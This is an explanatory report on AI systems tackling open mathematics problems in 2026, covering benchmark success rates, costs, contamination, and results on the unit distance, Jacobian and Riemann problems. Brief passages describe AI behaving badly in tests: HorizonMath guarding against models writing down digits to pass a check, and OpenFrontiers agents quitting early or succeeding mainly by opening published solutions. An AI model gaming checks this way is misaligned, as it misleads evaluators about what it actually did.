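Lean rejects an attempt that is one step short in the same way as a hopeless one. In the First Proof commentaries, Mohammed Abouzaid judged that the best attempts at question 8 had an error that long calculations could repair, while Nikhil Srivastava judged that the only serious attempt at question 4 could never work. Lean would have rejected all of these attempts without distinguishing them.

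The lack of partial credit makes search and training less efficient, but it does not explain why AI solved so few hard problems before May 2026. If it were the main obstacle, agents would have needed a graded score to solve them. AlphaProof Nexus ranked its unfinished proofs to address this lack, but the basic version without any ranking proved the same nine Erdős statements. And OpenAI's model wrote its solution to the unit distance problem in May as a prose proof.

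### Mathematics that Lean's library lacks

An agent that works in Lean can rely only on theorems that somebody has formalised. Feng and colleagues had Aletheia work in prose partly because Lean covers only a tiny part of the research literature. If an argument rests on a deep theorem that nobody has formalised, the agent may have to formalise it first, which can take much more work than the argument itself.

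If this explanation were right, agents working in prose would solve many more hard problems than agents working in Lean. Aletheia worked in prose and could search the web and cite any paper, yet it found new answers to only 4 of 700 problems. Nexus, working in Lean with a newer model, resolved 9 of 353 statements a few months later. The samples and models differ too much for a close comparison, but missing theorems can't explain failures in prose.

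The prediction that formal proofs would take a lot of work was accurate, as the enormous Lean version of the unit distance proof showed, but AI systems soon became able to do that work. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results by its Astra model, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that all ten came with Lean certificates. Gaps in Mathlib still affect which problems people can state in Lean and how much work a formal proof takes, but they no longer prevent formal proofs.

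### Long arguments and new concepts

Many mathematicians thought models could not sustain the long work that research requires. The First Proof team kept its proofs to about five pages because of the technical limits of the public models. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) says that AI's independent results had been short and elementary compared with human papers. If length was the obstacle, models should have solved harder problems as they learned to work for longer.

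In February OpenAI was training a model to reason for many hours while remaining rigorous. According to James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, an early version solved First Proof questions 9 and 10, and later versions solved at least three more over the following days as training continued. Public systems had also improved by June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one of four systems had an acceptable proof for 7 of 10 new lemmas. OpenAI's long Navier–Stokes paper followed in September. Of all the explanations, the one that has held up best is that earlier agents could not reason rigorously for long enough. But training a model to work for longer may also make it better at mathematics in general, and these results don't separate the two effects. The expectation that hard problems would take an AI months was too pessimistic, since even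 Anthropic's huge formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days.

Other mathematicians emphasised ideas over endurance. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that much of modern research is finding the right question and building a framework for answering it. Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture only because William Thurston and Richard Hamilton had developed new ways of thinking about geometric objects and how they change. In Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Abouzaid said that the correct AI solutions he had seen "have the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". On this view, AI would solve problems within reach of known methods but fail to solve famous ones.

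The unit distance problem was famous, and the model solved it without a new theory. It used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, said that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, without hesitation. The prediction was wrong about at least this one famous problem. A weaker version of the prediction is hard to test, because nobody can tell whether a problem needs a new concept until somebody has solved it. The First Proof team also says that it has no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can invent good definitions or conjectures, so its tests leave out the part of research that it considers most creative.

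### Few and cheap attempts

Perhaps AI solved so few hard problems because nobody had tried very hard. The First Proof team gave the models one attempt per prompt and expected that further prompting would produce better answers. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Price then gave each solution to a fresh copy of the model to check, and repeated this until the solution seemed to work. Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using public models were getting most of the new results, ahead of companies with better models.

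More computation helped in some cases. Aletheia's solution to First Proof question 7 used about ten times as much computation as any of its earlier solutions. Question 7 was also the hardest lemma in one sense, since a member of the First Proof team had listed it as an open problem in a 2023 book before he and two colleagues solved it.

But extra computation helps only up to a point. When Feng and colleagues gave Gemini Deep Think, the reasoning system behind Aletheia, more and more computation on olympiad problems, its accuracy rose and then levelled off. On exercises for PhD students, it levelled off at a much lower score. A better version of the model reached the same olympiad scores with about a hundredth of the computation. Feng and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone would not be enough for research problems.

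In later work, running many copies of smaller models did not solve the Nexus problems, and even GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, failed every time on most of Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős problems. Extra attempts help with problems that a model can already solve occasionally, but they did little for the hard problems of early 2026, which apparently needed better models.

### Daniel Litt's bet

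Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models for First Proof, and that ten would have been very surprising. The First Proof team's own test of the public models produced two.

Litt's longer-range forecast fared worse. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025 by itself and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave odds of three to one, which makes sense only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding. In his blog post *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* (20 February 2026), he wrote that he now expected to lose. OpenAI announced its unit distance result three months later.

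## How often do agents succeed when every attempt is counted?

Most of what the public knows about AI and open problems comes from announcements of successes. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) had earlier quoted him on "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Several tests in 2026 did count the failures. Their success rates range from 0% to 70%, mainly because the testers chose very different problems and defined success differently.

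### What an announcement leaves out

Adamczewski and Bloom list five faults in the usual evidence, four of them from Tao's lecture:

- Nobody outside the company knows how many problems the AI attempted, so there is a numerator without a denominator.
- The number of attempts and the computing cost are often secret.
- A skilled mathematician may have steered the model.
- Much of the solution may already have been in print, and so in the training data.
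- Different models rarely attempt the same problems, so nobody can say which is better or when the ability first appeared.

A test with a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and no human help removes all of these except the fourth. Using open problems mostly removes the fourth, because there is no complete solution to copy. A model can still combine published ideas, but mathematicians do that too, and it is often hard to judge how new the combination is.

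Tao also explains why people who argue about AI's ability in mathematics often misunderstand each other. He writes the claim as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields with some success rate. Two people can both say that AI does research mathematics while filling in every "some" differently. A success rate has a clear meaning only when the other terms are specified.

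### Sixty-eight hard Erdős problems

Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős from the 652 problems that were open on his website in August 2026. He had earlier criticised the use of his site to measure AI progress, because its problems vary so much in difficulty and many had attracted little effort. For this list he took the problems that seemed most difficult and interesting, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The list includes the Erdős–Straus conjecture. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the test began.

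Five models each attempted all 68 conjectures once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. They could delegate parts of the work to copies of themselves. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. The 340 attempts produced two proofs, which cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each.

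Adamczewski and Bloom had to correct the costs afterwards. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts had actually cost about $550 each, and a third success, on problem 1, was thrown out because it had cost $405. The other attempts failed despite receiving more than $300, so the undercharging could have hidden a success only if Astra paced itself badly because the running total it saw was too low.

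The scores may also understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of budget while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI accordingly concludes that breakthroughs by AI are "real but still fairly uncommon", at least when the model has to formalise its result within $300.

### More attempts at the same problems

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. These are not part of the benchmark score. Counting every attempt, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once:

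| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Graphs that are almost two-colourable but need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Whether a graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
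| 571 | How many edges a graph can have while avoiding a given smaller graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, two to five on each, and all of them failed. The whole exercise cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved, compared with roughly $10,000 in the benchmark run.

Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 completed attempts on the 61 conjectures, or about 7%. If the problems were equally hard and every attempt had the same 7% chance, we would expect successes on about 13 conjectures. Astra succeeded on only five, and ten of the 14 successes were on problems 74 and 126. One attempt was enough for problem 74, while a second or third attempt probably made the difference for problems 548 and 571. Extra attempts did not help on most of the conjectures.

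Three failures on a single problem are weak evidence that an agent can't solve it, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would fail three times in a row one time in eight. But 172 failures with no successes mean that the average chance of success per attempt across the 56 conjectures was probably below 2%. The chance may have been much higher for some conjectures, as long as it was lower for most.

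Problems 74 and 126 also seem to be solvable in several ways. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also used three. Problem 126 takes a set of n whole numbers and asks how many different primes must divide the sums of its pairs. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the number is at least a constant times log n, and Erdős wanted to know whether it eventually exceeds every multiple of log n. Astra's three proofs give at least a constant times n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). All three are fairly short and elementary. A problem with three short proofs is much easier to solve than one with a single long proof, but nobody could have known in advance that problem 126 had three short proofs.

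### Problem 1

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small the largest member, N, can be in a set of n positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The set {1, 2, 3} fails because 1 + 2 = 3, but {1, 2, 4, 8} works because each whole number has only one binary expansion.

Powers of two give N = 2^(n−1), which is half of 2^n. Some sets have a slightly smaller largest member. The 16 subsets of {3, 5, 6, 7} have 16 different sums (0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 21), so the largest of four numbers can be 7 instead of 8.

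A set of n positive integers, none larger than N, has 2^n subsets, and their sums all lie between 0 and nN. If the sums are all different, nN + 1 must be at least 2^n, so N is at least about 2^n/n. Erdős and Leo Moser improved this to a constant times 2^n/√n. Erdős conjectured that N is at least some fixed fraction of 2^n for every n. The best construction before 2026, by Tom Bohman, brought the fraction down to 0.22002.

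Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that no such fraction exists. For any ε > 0, there are sets with N at most ε·2^n. The lower bound of Erdős and Moser still holds, so the fraction can shrink towards zero but no faster than 1/√n.

The proof turns the question into one about vectors. If two different subsets have the same sum, subtracting one from the other gives a way to multiply each member of the set by 1, 0 or −1 (not all 0) so that the total is zero. A set works exactly when no such combination exists. Astra used linear algebra to construct a sequence of ever larger square matrices of fractions whose determinants approach zero. (The determinant measures how much a matrix stretches or shrinks volume.) Each matrix also has special properties that let one build a suitable set from it, and the shrinking determinants make N small compared with 2^n. Bloom rewrote the argument while trying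 to understand it, using lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found that version more natural.

The proof doesn't show how large n has to be before the fraction falls below a given ε. Bloom thinks a little more work would probably show this. Astra's two disproofs, which took 27 and 84 hours, appear to use the same argument, unlike its disproofs of problem 74.

### Seventeen solved by October

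By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark had been solved. This count includes solutions found with or without AI and at any cost, so it isn't a score for any model. Astra had already resolved five of the 17, and OpenAI's large release in early October contained many of the others.

Astra had failed at least once on each of the other twelve. Two months later all twelve had been solved, so those failures were poor evidence that the problems were out of reach. The difference was probably the model and the amount of computation, although the October solutions don't show how much each contributed.

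The solutions create a problem for the benchmark because future models may be trained on them. As of late October, no model that Epoch AI had evaluated had training data from after June 2026, so none could have been trained on a solution. For later models, Epoch AI can drop the conjectures solved before the model's training ended and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the test fair but each time leaves fewer, harder conjectures.

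### Easier conjectures and larger budgets

The same kind of test gives very different results on less famous questions. OEIS Open contains 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Adamczewski gave each model one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $50. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43%.

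Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were also among the models that resolved none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, even with a larger budget. Both tests used Lean, gave one attempt and allowed a proof or a disproof, so the difference in results must come almost entirely from the problems. Gemini had picked the sequence conjectures partly because they were not famous and suited automatic proof. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific mathematician, proposed 37% of them.

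Successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 cost $10 on average, but that figure excludes its 345 failed attempts. If each of those used the full $50, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 for each of the 147 conjectures the model resolved.

Larger budgets also bring diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in spending added only about ten percentage points to the share of conjectures resolved. If this continued, raising the limit from $200 to $2,000 would take the share from 44% to 54%, or about 50 more conjectures on the full set. But the 226 still unresolved would each use up another $1,800, bringing the extra cost to nearly $9,000 per new result. The success rate was still rising at $200, so more money would probably buy more theorems, but at a rapidly rising price.

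Adamczewski's agent was a plain loop with a shell, a text editor and a tool that reported the remaining budget. It resolved more than three times as many of the conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus, which resolved 44 at a similar cost per success. He connects this to the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods tend to beat elaborate expert designs as computing power grows. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of agent design, because Nexus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two and three months later. His tests within a single model are better evidence, and in those, adding subagents, memory and a to-do list made no difference to the score.

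### Solving what others have just solved

An agent's failure on an open problem may mean only that the problem is beyond anyone's reach. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, avoided this difficulty by testing agents on problems that were not solved until 2026. From 12,151 open-problem records, they built a benchmark of 200 problems with Lean statements, 110 recently solved and 90 still open. They ran seven agents on 40 of the solved problems and 10 of the open ones, with three hours per attempt.

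Without internet access, the agents each solved between 0 and 3 of the 40 already solved problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two OpenAI models typically gave up within about four minutes of the 180 available. When Yao and colleagues restarted the agents and told them how much time was left, GPT-6.1 Sol went from 2 solutions to 7, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0 to 4. A low score can therefore partly reflect how readily an agent gives up. But most of Sonnet's longer attempts ended with the model repeating that it could make no progress.

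The successes were concentrated in very few problems, as they had been with the Erdős conjectures. In the runs without internet access and those limited to papers from before 2026, the agents produced 53 solutions, 44 of them to the same three problems. Humans had originally solved all three with short constructions. Agents solved one of the 21 problems that Yao and colleagues rated most important, in a single run.

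With full access to the web, the best agent solved 27 of the 40 problems. But in 167 of the 181 successful web attempts, the agent first opened a page with the solution. On Problem 152, for example, one of those Nexus had resolved, none of the 28 attempts without the live web succeeded, while 11 of the 14 with it did, each after the agent had opened the problem's page or its discussion thread. No agent solved an open problem without a published solution to work from. Anyone who tests an agent that can search the web therefore has to check what it read.

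Contamination is possible even without web access. An AI system is credited with the main idea in the published solutions to 55 of the 110 solved problems. Yao and colleagues reasoned that a model from the same company may in effect have seen the answer, so they also computed scores that excluded problems credited to that company's AI and problems solved before the model's training ended. On that stricter list, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 4 of 15. None of the seven agents used the strongest models available in autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so these rates are lower than the best possible at the time.

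### Referees and checking programs

First Proof's second round, which was limited to models public by 28 May 2026, had the highest success rate. Tao describes it as an independent assessment on genuinely new mathematics. The ten problems were again lemmas with unpublished proofs, and human referees judged the answers. For seven of the ten, at least one of the four AI systems wrote a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

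According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the organisers insisted after the first round on doing the prompting themselves, because otherwise it wasn't clear what they were testing. Litt said that in the first round the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", which is easy to forget when headlines report only the correct answers.

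Seven out of ten is the combined result of four systems. If no two had solved the same problem, they could have reached seven by averaging fewer than two solutions each. The problems were also short lemmas that somebody had already proved, so known mathematics was enough to prove them all.

Other benchmarks ask for concrete objects and check them with programs. HorizonMath, by Erik Wang and colleagues, has 101 problems of three kinds: conjectured exact formulas, optimisation problems, and objects that may or may not exist. A model that proposes an exact formula for a constant passes if the formula matches the constant to many decimal places. HorizonMath uses a second language model as a judge to stop models from simply writing down the digits. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a match is only evidence, and Wang and colleagues say that such formulas are best regarded as conjectures until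 somebody proves them. Passing HorizonMath therefore establishes less than proving a statement in Lean.

FrontierMath: Open Problems had 50 problems after its expansion in July 2026. One of its purposes, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), is to supply "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics. Epoch AI runs each new model four times on every problem, with a limit of a million tokens of output per run. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

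Keeping this denominator fixed has been hard. In March Epoch AI removed a problem that an AI had solved, after deciding that no solution to it would be worth publishing. In July it removed two more because their checking programs were faulty, and a third because the problem wasn't notable enough. These decisions are sensible, but removing problems once they prove easy also removes some of AI's successes. In June Epoch AI also stopped showing failed AI attempts on its website, so visitors can no longer see there how often models failed on each problem.

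The number of successes is also uncertain, because it depends on who gets the credit. In August a team found a polynomial with Galois group M23, and one member said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI recorded the problem as solved by humans, because it credited AI only when the main ideas came unambiguously from AI. A day later it recorded the Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, the first open case of the Hadamard conjecture, as solved by AI. This decision was provisional, because the announcement credited three humans as well as Claude. In September Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label, after people had solved several problems by directing a model step by step. They would probably have failed without the model.

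### OpenAI's four thousand problems

The largest published count of attempts comes from OpenAI, which said it had given an internal model about 4,000 problems. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 papers by the model, which form 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dividing the 372 groups by the 4,000 problems gives a rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the groups are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. If only full solutions count, the rate is about 6%.

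Almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt. By contrast, OpenAI used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes proof, according to Scientific American, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. There were exceptions, such as the release's strongest result on the Riemann hypothesis, which did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more.

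As with OEIS Open, averaging only the successes leaves out the failures. If the model also spent three hours on each failed problem, each result took about 32 hours of computing, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000. The top of that range is near the $10,000 per resolution in the FrontierMath Erdős run, but the estimate is so loose that the agreement may be a coincidence.

On 10 October, 42% of the 372 results had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI promised to add more, and by November Buzzard counted 290 results with Lean code, some of it covering only part of the result. For results without Lean proofs, readers have to find the mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because of errors, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. By 10 October it had repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on this scale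 as normal for research mathematics, and 17 of 722 papers is a small share. But that count was made after four days, when specialists had hardly begun to read the papers. Errors can also spread, because some of the papers depend on others. For example, the 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem uses two other new results from the release.

OpenAI disclosed much more than most companies had before. It gave the number of problems attempted and an estimate of the computing used, but it released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and people outside the company can't rerun the test because the model was unreleased.

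A success rate also covers only the first steps of what mathematicians want from a solution. Tao distinguishes five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and making it part of the field's standard theory. He warns that AI could produce proofs faster than people can get them through the later stages. In August, the Erdős site already had dozens of AI-written proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to check.

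### Why the rates differ

| Test | Problems | System | Budget per problem | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 difficult open conjectures | GPT-6 Astra | $300 | 3% |
| OEIS Open | 492 little-studied open conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 30% |
| OEIS Open, random subset | 100 of the same | Claude Fable 5 | $200 | 44% |
| OpenFrontiers, no internet | 40 problems solved in 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 hours | 18% |
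| First Proof, second round | 10 lemmas with unpublished proofs | Best of four systems | Tens to hundreds of dollars | 70% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 chosen by OpenAI | Internal model | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro per success | 9%, or 6% for full solutions |

The rates in the last column are not a sound basis for ranking the systems. Claude Fable 5 scored 44% on one test and zero on FrontierMath Erdős with similar tools, so a rate on one kind of problem is a poor guide to the rate on another. Two of the tests also used only problems that are certain to have a solution. Success means a Lean proof in the first four rows, a referee's approval in the fifth, and in the last, a paper that OpenAI considered worth releasing, even if it solves only part of the problem.

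Comparisons on the same set of problems are more informative. On the 492 sequence conjectures, the best published success rate rose from 9% with AlphaProof Nexus to 30% with the models of late spring 2026. On the 68 Erdős conjectures, the total solved by anyone rose from 2 in the benchmark run to 17 by late October. Part of that increase came from more attempts and spending, so it overstates how much the models improved.

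The release also suggests that fame is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for an AI. Leech and colleagues found that it included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important. That is 18%, about twice the rate for all 4,000 problems, although important problems would be expected to be harder. OpenAI may have raised the figure by trying harder on these problems or trying them more than once. The rate may also be higher because famous problems come with decades of partial results, which give a model that has read them more to work with.

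## Which famous problems have AI systems solved since May 2026, and how?

Between May and early December 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, then the best-known open question in mathematics. An OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture in an ordinary paper that experts could read. A mathematician working with Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture by finding a formula that anyone who knows calculus can check by hand. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released as Lean code without a full written version, and nobody has read all of it.

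### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n. A finer grid gives more. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and the two numbers in each sum can be swapped or made negative. Shrinking this grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into one unit, which gives nearly 8n pairs.

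The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. A product of k different primes of this kind gives each point 4 × 2^k neighbours. But each new prime is larger than the last, and the grid has to grow with the product, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for every δ > 0 the number of pairs is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

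OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its internal models had disproved this. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the construction as a combination of number fields and an argument of Golod and Shafarevich. The grid shows why number fields help. If one writes the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, then 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Each prime in the product splits into a pair of factors in this way, and choosing one factor from each pair produces the 2^k. A number field is a larger number system of the same sort, in which one small prime can split into many pairs. The construction then goes roughly like this:

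1. Take a number field in which every number has d different representations as a point in the plane.
2. Choose a few small primes that each split into d pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair leads to at least c^d special numbers, for some c > 1, that lie at distance exactly 1 from zero in all d representations.
3. Collect all the numbers with a certain denominator that lie within a fixed distance of zero in every representation. There are about A^d of them, for some constant A.
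4. Plot each of these numbers using just one of its representations. If two of them differ by a special number, their points are exactly one unit apart.

This gives n = A^d points, and a typical point has about c^d neighbours, which equals n^δ for δ = log c / log A. If c were 2 and A were 1,000, δ would be about 0.1. The conjecture fails if δ does not shrink to zero as d grows, so c and A must stay fixed. In most families of number fields, A grows with d and δ shrinks to zero, as it does for the grid. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s that some infinite families of fields avoid this growth, and the construction uses their result.

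Nine mathematicians verified the short prose proof in the traditional way, by reading it, and wrote an explanation of it. The enormous Lean version came later. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, so more than one company's models could apparently find the idea that spring.

It is harder to say how much people contributed to finding the proof. OpenAI credits its model, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that nobody has published the prompts and conversations behind announcements like this one.

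### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map of three-dimensional space takes a point (x, y, z) to three polynomials in x, y and z. Some of these maps are reversible, such as the map to (x, y + x², z), where subtracting x² recovers y. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, offers a simple test for whether such a map is reversible.

The test uses the map's nine partial derivatives, arranged in a 3 × 3 matrix. The determinant of this matrix measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. If a map has a polynomial inverse, its determinant and the inverse's determinant must multiply to 1, and two polynomials can multiply to 1 only if both are constant. So every such map has a constant, nonzero determinant. The conjecture was that the converse also holds, for complex numbers and in any number of dimensions.

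There is good reason to believe the conjecture, because the map sends nearby points to different places wherever the determinant isn't zero. A counterexample would have to do this around every point and still send two distant points to the same place. Nobody had found a polynomial map that did both, though other functions can. For example, the derivative of e^z is never zero, yet e^0 and e^(2πi) are both 1.

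On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented one in three dimensions and said that he had discovered it using Claude Fable 5. With u = 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to these three values:

F₁ = u³z + y²u(3u + 1)

F₂ = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To check that it is a counterexample, one has to find two points with the same image and show that the determinant is constant. The points are the easy part:

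| Point (x, y, z) | u | Image (F₁, F₂, F₃) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |

For the point in the middle row, F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

A computer algebra system can multiply out the determinant almost instantly and get −2. One can also do it by hand with a change of variables. Let r = 5 − 3u − x²z and q = ur. Then F₃ = xr, and a little algebra gives

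F₁F₃² = q² + qr − q³ and F₂F₃ = 4q + 2r − 3q².

Now go from (x, y, z) to (F₁, F₂, F₃) in three stages, each with a simple determinant:

| Stage | Determinant |
|---|---|
| (x, y, z) to (x, u, r) | −x³ |
| (x, u, r) to (F₃, q, r) | r² |
| (F₃, q, r) to (F₁, F₂, F₃) | 2r/F₃³ |

By the chain rule, the determinant of the whole map is the product, −2x³r³/F₃³. Since F₃ = xr, this equals −2. The calculation requires x and r to be nonzero, but a polynomial that equals −2 at all such points equals −2 everywhere.

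The same variables show why several points share an image. If one eliminates r from the two equations above, one gets

q³ − 2q² + F₂F₃q − 2F₁F₃² = 0.

Each choice of image therefore gives a cubic equation for q. A cubic usually has three different roots, and when F₃ isn't zero, each root corresponds to a different point (x, y, z).

Finding such a map is much harder than checking it. A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has up to 120 coefficients, so a map has up to 360. Its determinant can have 1,330 coefficients, and all but one must be zero. Most choices fail, and nobody knew whether any would work.

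Within a day, others verified the counterexample in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and Tao wrote an explanation. The check fits on a page, so few people needed the proof assistant. Epoch AI looks for this generator–verifier gap in its open problems, meaning that a solution is hard to find but easy to check.

The map also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates and leave them unchanged. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which remains wide open.

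The result is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone. Claude Fable 5 resolved none of the 68 Erdős conjectures when it worked alone with up to $300 per conjecture. With Alpöge, it disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for 87 years. His guidance may account for the difference, or the Jacobian conjecture may suit a model better than the Erdős problems, or he may have given it far more attempts. The announcement doesn't establish which explanation is right.

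### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The zeta function begins as an infinite sum,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

For s = 2, this adds up to π²/6, or about 1.645. The sum is finite only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one natural way to extend the function to every other complex number except s = 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

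This matters because the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate, an integral that goes back to Gauss, gives about 78,628, which is about 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never grows much faster than √x, where x is the number we count up to. A zero with real part 0.6 would at times make the error about as large as x^0.6. For x = 10^30, that is around 10^18 instead of 10^15.

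Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that somebody claims to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all the proofs are wrong. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved it. The note came with Lean code that also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ….

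### How the proof works, and who found it

Mathematicians already had proofs of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials over a finite number system take the place of whole numbers. One, by Sergei Stepanov, works by counting zeros. To bound the number N of solutions of an equation, one constructs a polynomial of degree D that has a zero repeated ℓ times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so N is at most D/ℓ. The bound is strong only if ℓ is large. To show that a zero repeats, one differentiates the polynomial, but nobody had a good equivalent of differentiation for whole numbers.

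The new proof derives from Stepanov's, according to the note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge writes that he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for whole numbers. Those ideas led them to replace repeated zeros with chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X theta lifts, each replacing one repetition. Alpöge says that by the end Claude was far ahead of him.

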